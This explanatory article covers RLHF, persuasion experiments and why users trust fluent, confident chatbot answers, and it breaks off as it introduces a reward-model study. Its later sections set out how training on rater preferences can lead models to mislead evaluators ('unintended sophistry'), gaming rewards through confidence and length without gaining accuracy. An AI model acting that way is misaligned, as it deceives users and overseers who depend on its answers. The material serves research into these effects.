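# How persuasive aligned language models are, and why users trust their fluent answers

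## What alignment training does, and how persuasion and trust are measured

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers train them further to follow instructions and behave as intended, and a model with this extra training is called aligned, whether or not the training succeeded. An aligned model writes clear, orderly prose on almost any subject, even when the content is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that these conversations can shift political views. Researchers therefore study how much such conversations change opinions, and whether the people who believe a model have good reason to.

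### From predicting text to answering questions

Before alignment training, a model only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, but the training changes the text that follows. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B runs on into senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which went through alignment training, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

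Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. The recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the easiest to follow. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests (roughly 10,000, by Lambert's count) and the model learns to predict those answers piece by piece, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. After this step, the model answers a question instead of adding more questions like it.

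Imitation shows the model one good answer but gives no hint of which of two decent answers is better. So the developer collects comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks one; InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score that fits the raters' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

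$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. This probability depends only on the difference in scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

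The formula gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent groups of raters who want different things. It is widely used, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points to several other well-documented problems with it. The formula also has no term for truth. The score records what raters picked, and raters cannot always tell which answer is correct.

In the next step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its usual objective is

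$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

$\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and the model's answers to them, so the first term is the expected reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It averages $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the new model's answers, so it is zero when nothing has changed. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Developers include the penalty because the reward model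 only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximize its scores without restraint ends up with high-scoring answers that read badly.

This step can turn a mild, steady preference among raters, such as one for a certain tone, into a strong tendency in the model. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start and one has a reward one point higher, so that 73% of raters would choose it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model gives that answer in 88% of the cases where it gives one of the two. With $\beta = 0.1$, it practically always does. Real training only approximates this solution, but it generally shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

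The last step, writing a system prompt, involves no training. A developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. The prompt may give the date, correct an awkward behaviour, or tell the model to answer like a pirate (Lambert's example). It may also tell the model to argue for a policy.

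Training recipes have become more complex since 2022. According to Lambert, leading models now go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces raters' preferences with a check on whether a sum is right or a program works. No such check exists for questions about immigration policy or leaving a job, so training for those still relies mostly on preference scores. Lambert says preference training mainly affects style and makes answers feel "reliable, warm, and engaging". He rejects the idea that post-training as a whole only changes style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also raises scores on reasoning tests. The developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes, so when a commercial model is especially convincing,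 outsiders can usually only infer which training stage made it so.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect, while manipulation deceives them or bypasses their judgment. A chatbot that argues for a sugar tax and cites a trial the user can look up is persuading her. If it invents the trial, or plays on her fear for her child's health so that she stops weighing the case, it is manipulating her.

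Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently, which matters when comparing their results. In their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, and they define deception as manipulation through false beliefs. They note that other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as only partly overlapping.

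Definitions of manipulation differ in substance as well as wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats influence as manipulative when the target lacks full awareness or understanding of it. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as manipulative when it circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. The second definition can cover a man who notices that a chatbot is flattering him, understands why, and gives in anyway, but the first does not easily cover this case.

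Deception between people ordinarily requires an intent to mislead, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can have one. Jones and Bergen drop this requirement, so they count a made-up court case that a user believes as deception even if it was an error. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce the truth but produces falsehoods where rewards or instructions favour them. Akbulut and colleagues keep the word "deliberately" in their definition. Jones and Bergen also suggest describing mechanisms instead of motives. A model's output may look persuasive because the pre-training text contained persuasion, because fine-tuning rewarded it, or because the model was prompted to persuade. These mechanisms correspond to the stages of training and use described above.

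Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, so they measure both how often a model uses manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. In their nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. Counting cues in a transcript is therefore a poor way to estimate influence. Nor does a change of opinion show that a model was manipulative, because the change may come from good arguments, bad ones or a mixture. Jones and Bergen doubt that manipulation can be clearly separated from other persuasion in cases such as the selective use of true facts. Most experiments measure only the change, whatever produced it.

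### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is acting on its output. The distinction goes back to Lee and See's work on industrial automation, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to chatbots, applies it to language models. Trust and reliance often differ. Someone in a hurry may use an answer she half doubts, while someone who thinks highly of the model may ignore its answer because he knows the subject better. Whatever the level of trust, reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own judgment, the task and the available alternatives. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance, when people follow a system that is mistaken or worse than they are, from under-reliance, when they ignore one that would have done better.

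*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness. One can test this by changing the system's trustworthiness and seeing whether trust changes too. Suppose a user believes a chatbot's medical answers because they come in tidy numbered steps. She would still believe them if the answers got worse but kept the same format, so her trust is unwarranted even when the answers are right. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way. Trust is therefore a problem when it doesn't follow reliability, not simply when it is high. One sign of this problem is a calibration gap, the difference between how often users think a model is right and how often it is. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature review, separates cognitive trust, a judgment that the information is accurate, from affective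 trust, the feeling that the system has the user's interests at heart. Users could feel affective trust in a model even when its information is inaccurate.

Questionnaires can measure trust, but reliance has to be observed in behaviour. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with lawyers' use of AI, describes this measurement as two rates: how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are needed because a lawyer who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while one who rejects everything scores the reverse. For the same reason, general warnings against AI are a doubtful remedy, as less trust may only mean that people avoid the tool altogether.

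*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often use the share of a system's suggestions that people follow as evidence about both trust and reliance. A headline about trust may therefore be based on behaviour alone. Both rates also require a known right answer for every item. Many health questions have no answer that a researcher can score, and political questions have one even less often.

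### How a persuasion experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard design in experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant first rated their agreement with statements on one political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in writing. Participants randomly assigned to the treatment group then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, for two to ten turns and nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answered the same questions again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' mean opinions afterwards.

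A hypothetical example shows why a control group is needed. Two hundred people rate their agreement with the statement "The country should build more nuclear power stations" and are randomly assigned to two groups of 100. Both groups start with a mean rating of 45. After the treatment group hears an argument, its mean is 58, a rise of 13 points. The control group hears no argument, but its mean still rises by 3 points to 48, perhaps because the first round of questions made people think about the issue. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final means, 58 − 48 = 10 points.

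A 10-point rise in the mean does not imply that 10% of people changed sides. Researchers often call points on this scale "percentage points", which makes the two easy to confuse. The rows below count anyone above 50 as a supporter and show three ways the same treatment group could have reached a mean of 58, when its mean would have been 48 without the conversation.

| Opinions without the conversation | Opinions with it | Mean shift | Share who changed sides |
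|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 20, half at 76 | Half at 30, half at 86 | 10 points | 0% |
| 70% at 45, 30% at 55 | 70% at 55, 30% at 65 | 10 points | 70% |
| 10% at 0, 40% at 30, 50% at 72 | The 10% go to 100, the rest stay | 10 points | 10% |

The two quantities also differ in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversation with an AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average and 48% of people who initially opposed the position ended up supporting it. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. The second covers only initial opponents, and it includes any who would have switched without being persuaded.

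Effects from different studies can be compared only if their control groups are similar. In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic, so the measured effect comes from the persuasion rather than from chatting with a model. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so they measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This is a harder test, so a smaller effect would not mean that the model is less persuasive.

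Dropouts can spoil the randomisation. If people annoyed by a chatbot leave before the last question, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In their 2025 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions. They reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their first opinion, and the main results held.

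Participants normally give the second rating minutes after the conversation. They are paid to take part, and some may say what they think the researchers hope to hear. Later follow-ups reduce this problem, since politeness is unlikely to last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their 2026 experiments five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect among those they reached had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect was still distinguishable from zero, so politeness cannot account for all of the original one.

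## Why fluent and confident answers are believed

People who ask a chatbot a question usually don't know the answer, so they have to judge the reply partly by how easily it reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds and how friendly it is. Experimenters can vary these qualities while keeping the facts the same, and measure how people's belief in the answer changes.

### Fluent writing and ornate writing

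Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that were easy to read against a white background and some in colours that were hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true more often, even though the colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is. A common explanation is that familiar claims are easier to process, so people take ease as a sign that they have met a claim before and that it is probably true.

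Writing that is easy to read is different from writing that sounds learned. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words in texts with longer ones, and readers rated the writers of the more complex versions as less intelligent. If the same holds for chatbots, a plain answer should convince more people than one full of long words.

*Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview published by the University of British Columbia, describes conversations in which either GPT-4 (an earlier OpenAI model) or a human tried to persuade people. GPT-4 used more words of seven letters or more, such as "longevity" and "investment", and the researcher guessed that this may have made it seem more authoritative. That guess is compatible with Oppenheimer's result, because "investment" is long but few readers find it difficult. GPT-4 also wrote eight sentences for every two from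 a human, agreed with people more often and gave practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. To separate the effect of expert vocabulary from these other differences, an experimenter would have to present the same argument in technical and in everyday terms.

Some users say they trust an answer because it feels right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots stayed confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Fluency could explain these remarks, but people would also say this about a well-reasoned answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare what users believe with how often the model is right.

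### Measuring the calibration gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while users believe on average that each answer has an 80% chance of being right. The calibration gap is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points, which means users expect 20 wrong answers when there are 40.

The gap does not show whether users can pick out the wrong answers. Researchers therefore use other measures, including the expected calibration error, or ECE:

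$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort all $N$ answers into $M$ groups according to how likely the user thought each one was to be right. $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average probability the user gave them of being right, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that were right. An ECE of zero means that this average probability equals the share of right answers in every group.

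The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that the user had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A user who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always has more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones scores 1.

The table applies these measures to three imaginary users of the model that is right 60% of the time.

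| The user's belief in each answer | Calibration gap | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the 60 right answers, 57.5% for the 40 wrong ones | 20 points | 0.26 | 1 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose all three users look up any answer they consider less than 70% likely to be right. The user who is 80% confident in every answer looks up nothing and accepts 40 wrong answers. The user who is 57.5% confident in the wrong answers looks up only those 40, although her ECE is the worst of the three. The perfectly calibrated user looks up all 100 answers. So a smaller calibration gap helps users most when they can also tell right answers from wrong ones.

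*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For trivia, they had the model judge whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

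They define the calibration gap as the difference between human confidence and this internal confidence, whereas the example above compares belief with accuracy. With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how often the models were right, and human confidence had a much higher ECE than model confidence. People could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

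Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. With GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, the same as everyone else's. The size of these errors depends partly on which questions were asked. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The same high confidence would be less misplaced on easier questions or with a newer, more accurate model.

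### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded, making nine versions in all. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The bare ones, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still in answers with long explanations. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was above 100 for short explanations against bare answers and 25 for long explanations against short ones. But the extra text did not help people spot mistakes. Their AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was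 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, which is about four to one in favour of no difference.

Long explanations also contain more reasons than short ones, so the experiment does not show that people respond to word count alone. Language models can produce a full explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, which may mislead readers who reasonably expect wrong answers to be harder to justify at length. A later experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources.

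### Confident wording

How sure an answer sounds can matter even more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that opened with different phrases. The experimenters simulated the answers so that a real model's facts and style would not affect the results.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
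| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may well be due to chance, though the overall pattern is too large to be. The pattern also shows that people will rely on an answer without a strong claim of certainty, since they relied on the mild "I would say it's" about half the time.

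Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with real model output. People's confidence fell when the explanation opened with "I am somewhat sure" instead of "I am sure", and fell again with "I am not sure". To simulate a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, they then kept only the cases in their existing data where a doubtful answer had doubtful wording or a confident answer had confident wording. People's calibration and discrimination both improved in these cases.

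However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted, so a hedge is more useful to someone who can look things up.

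Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong, presented under the name of a fictional search engine. Some saw only plain answers. For the rest, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

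| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

Compared with answers without hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" lowered users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, both by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" made no statistically significant difference to either. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was that first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. The results therefore don't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal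 ones, and they give developers a commercial reason to leave first-person hedges out.

The gain in accuracy came mostly from questions on which the system was wrong. People answered 64.7% of these questions correctly without AI, but only 33.0% with unhedged AI answers. The first-person group answered 52.0% correctly when the wrong answer had a hedge and 43.6% when it did not. Since 43.6% is also higher than 33.0%, hedges on some answers may have made people warier of the others. Where the system was right, first-person hedges lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%, while impersonal hedges lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1%. Kim and colleagues label this breakdown exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

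Even when the AI hedged its answers, people did no better than those who had no AI. This was partly due to the study's design, in which half the system's answers were wrong, and partly because people with AI often skipped their own internet search. Participants without AI drew on their own search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for those given unhedged AI answers. Skipping the search would have done much less damage if the system had been right nine times in ten.

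These results give developers a reason to make models hedge when they are unsure. Preference training can discourage hedging, since raters tend to favour assertive answers.

### Conversational tone

Liao and Sundar tested the effect of a chatbot's conversational style in *Chat but Verify* (2026). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a question from a list and received a false answer that was either highly conversational or less so. People found the highly conversational answers more credible.

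According to the researchers, this happened because a conversational style made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. The effect extended to claims that should have raised doubts on their own. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State University's account of the study, gives the example of the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

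Liao and Sundar also tested whether giving people a way to check the answer would help. Participants saw no verification feature, a small warning icon, a button they had to click to continue, or an optional button. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People who clicked a button found the false information less credible. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when checking was optional.

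This result has two limitations. People who click an optional button may be more sceptical to begin with, so clicking may not be what lowered their trust. And since every answer in the experiment was false, any fall in trust counted as an improvement. The study cannot show whether the buttons would also reduce trust in correct answers.

Yazan and colleagues ran an experiment on warmth with 199 people and six factual questions. Half of the chatbot's answers to each person were right and half were wrong. To keep the content the same, the researchers had a model rewrite neutral answers in a warm style, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. The opening is also mild flattery, which can itself increase trust. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

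When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed more often with the warm version, which roughly doubled the estimated odds that a given person picked the chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.030). Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy for the same questions. Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone could switch from another wrong answer to the chatbot's without becoming less accurate. The evidence that warmth affects agreement is fairly weak, because the effect was not significant when the chatbot's right and wrong answers were combined (p = 0.077).

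Warmth did not detectably change how often people looked things up either. Looking things up depended mostly on habit. For all six questions, 82 participants opened ordinary web pages, while 63 never opened any. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less. Such strong habits make it more plausible that the people who clicked Liao and Sundar's optional button were already sceptical.

### Arguing less with a machine

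A chatbot's influence may also depend on whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person, even when the text is the same. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

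Tomaino traces this to a belief, found in pilot studies, that AI is harder to persuade than a human. Many participants thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Arguing with it seemed pointless, so they raised fewer of the objections that help people defend a view. Liao and Sundar propose a different mechanism, in which a conversational chatbot gains credibility because it seems less like a machine. Both could happen in the same conversation, since a user may like how a chatbot talks and still see no point in contradicting it.

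Results from other experiments are mixed. The magazine Reason reports on a study of debates in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than people who believed it was human. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts the ego less. But participants formed this belief themselves, so finding an argument strong may have led them to believe that an AI had written it. Tomaino and Jung avoided this problem by assigning the belief at random.

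PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, a news report on another experiment, describes a counterexample in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI did write in slightly simpler and less varied language. The stakes may explain the difference from Tomaino's result, since few people care about exercise times as much as a believer cares about a conspiracy theory, but nobody has tested both kinds of topic with the same method.

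### A study in which trust did not change

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, found no effect of response style on trust. They asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who needed a headline, and showed them suggestions in 11 styles. Some came with no explanation, some with an explanation before or after the headline, and some with a deliberately false one. Participants rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5. The average was close to 4, and ratings did not differ significantly between styles (p = 0.60).

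The same people did distinguish between the styles when they ranked them side by side. They ranked responses with an explanation above one that only included a claim of careful thought, and they ranked false explanations lower. Sharma and colleagues point out that chatbots normally show one answer at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to everyday use. They interpret the results to mean that people can recognize a misleading explanation when a better one is next to it, but tend to trust it otherwise.

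A p-value of 0.60 does not show that the styles earned equal trust. It means only that differences of the observed size would be common if style made no difference at all. How small an effect the study could have found depends on how much ratings vary. Suppose each person rated both of two styles, and the differences between those ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point. A simple comparison with 99 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of

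$$\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\sqrt{99}} \approx 0.28 \text{ points}$$

where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. First-person hedges lowered confidence by 0.29 points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, also on a five-point scale. A study of this size would probably find an effect that large, and would usually miss one half as large. It therefore counts against a big effect of explanation style on stated trust in this task, but leaves room for a modest one.

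The study conflicts less with the experiments on length and confident wording than it seems to. A headline has no single correct answer, so participants were not judging whether the model was right, and a question about trusting "this assistant" may barely detect differences between single responses. Sharma and colleagues also did not set out to vary fluency. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the text, and no group saw clumsy or hard-to-read suggestions. The ratings near 4 for every style could mean that people trust readable prose whatever explanation comes with it, or that participants ticked "somewhat agree" out of politeness.

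## How training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing

The raters who compare answers for a developer respond to length, tone and confidence just as users do. When a rater picks a wrong answer because it sounds confident, that choice becomes training data. If many raters make the same mistake, the model learns to write more wrong answers that sound confident.

### From a rater's mistake to a model's habit

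Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain this process with three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward, $R^*$, measures what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Measuring it usually requires experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the approval of evaluators who have limited time. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that reinforcement learning optimizes, normally the reward model's output.

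Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge a wrong answer about a long report. She can tell immediately that the answer sounds confident, but to check whether it is true she would have to find the right page. She runs out of time and approves it, so $R^{\text{human}}$ is high although $R^*$ is low. The reward model learns from thousands of such judgments to give confident-sounding answers a high $R^{\text{train}}$, even on questions that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning then makes these answers more common.

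Training on human ratings makes wrong answers more convincing only if raters tend to err in the same direction. Ratings also contain a lot of random noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other. Random disagreement makes a reward model less precise, but the model learns to favour a particular style only when most raters lean towards it.

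Sometimes a model raises the training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, in a way that people easily notice. Wen and colleagues mention a model whose summaries scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable, which a developer would notice after reading a few. The problem is much harder to notice if human ratings, $R^{\text{human}}$, rise along with $R^{\text{train}}$ but actual correctness, $R^*$, does not, because a developer who spot-checks the answers can be misled in the same way as the other human evaluators. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model gets better at convincing people that it is right when it is wrong, although nobody set out to train it to mislead.

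### What raters notice and what they miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well a single quality rating captures different kinds of error. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts for overall quality, and another marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are also easier to spot. The crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect.

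In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked some of the texts themselves and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. The comparison depends on the researchers' own checking, which they admit was not strictly unbiased.

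Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of overall quality. This may partly be because good answers sound more assertive, so it does not prove that raters reward assertiveness for its own sake. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. Llama 2 13B differs from the other models in many ways, so the comparison cannot establish why it was more assertive.

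The best-known bias of early reward models was a preference for long answers. Wen and colleagues summarize a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model was trained on a score learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The model began to write long answers of lower quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), long answers are over-represented among the answers raters choose, so a reward model can use length as a stand-in for quality.

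Human raters are also biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* found this bias when it examined base models, fine-tuned models, reward models and preference data for the origin of models' overconfidence, and it identifies RLHF as a key contributor. The nine models it tested in 2023 hardly ever expressed doubt unless asked to. When they were asked how sure they were, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Users relied on a plain statement such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on one that claimed certainty. Training can therefore make an answer more convincing by removing expressions of doubt, without adding claims of certainty.

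### A worked example

Suppose raters care about whether an answer is correct but find confidence easier to recognize. A reward model trained on their ratings might give an answer 0.5 points for being correct and 1.0 for sounding confident. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean that raters would choose the correct one of two equally confident answers 62% of the time, and the confident one of two equally correct answers 73% of the time.

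Now a wrong, confident answer (1.0 points) competes with a right, hedged one (0.5 points). The probability that a rater prefers the wrong answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.0-0.5)}} \approx 0.62$$

Training enlarges this modest majority. If the two answers were equally likely at first and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the 50:50 split becomes about 88:12 in favour of the wrong answer.

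A real model can also write answers that are both right and confident. The table shows the effect of the same scores and $\beta$ when all four kinds of answer start out equally likely.

| Answer | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1.5 | 25% | 86.5% |
| Wrong and confident | 1.0 | 25% | 11.7% |
| Right and hedged | 0.5 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.0 | 25% | 0.2% |

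Training has raised this model's share of right answers from 50% to 88%. But 98% of the remaining wrong answers now sound confident, up from half, so users can rarely tell from the tone that an answer might be wrong.

The result is worse if the model cannot determine which answer is right. Suppose it earns the 0.5 points for correctness half the time and has no way to improve. It can still earn the 1.0 points for confidence more often. The share of confident answers rises from half to 98%, and the average score rises with it, while accuracy stays at 50%.

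### Current reward models

Developers have known about these biases for several years and have tried to remove them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models to see how well those efforts had worked. Four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

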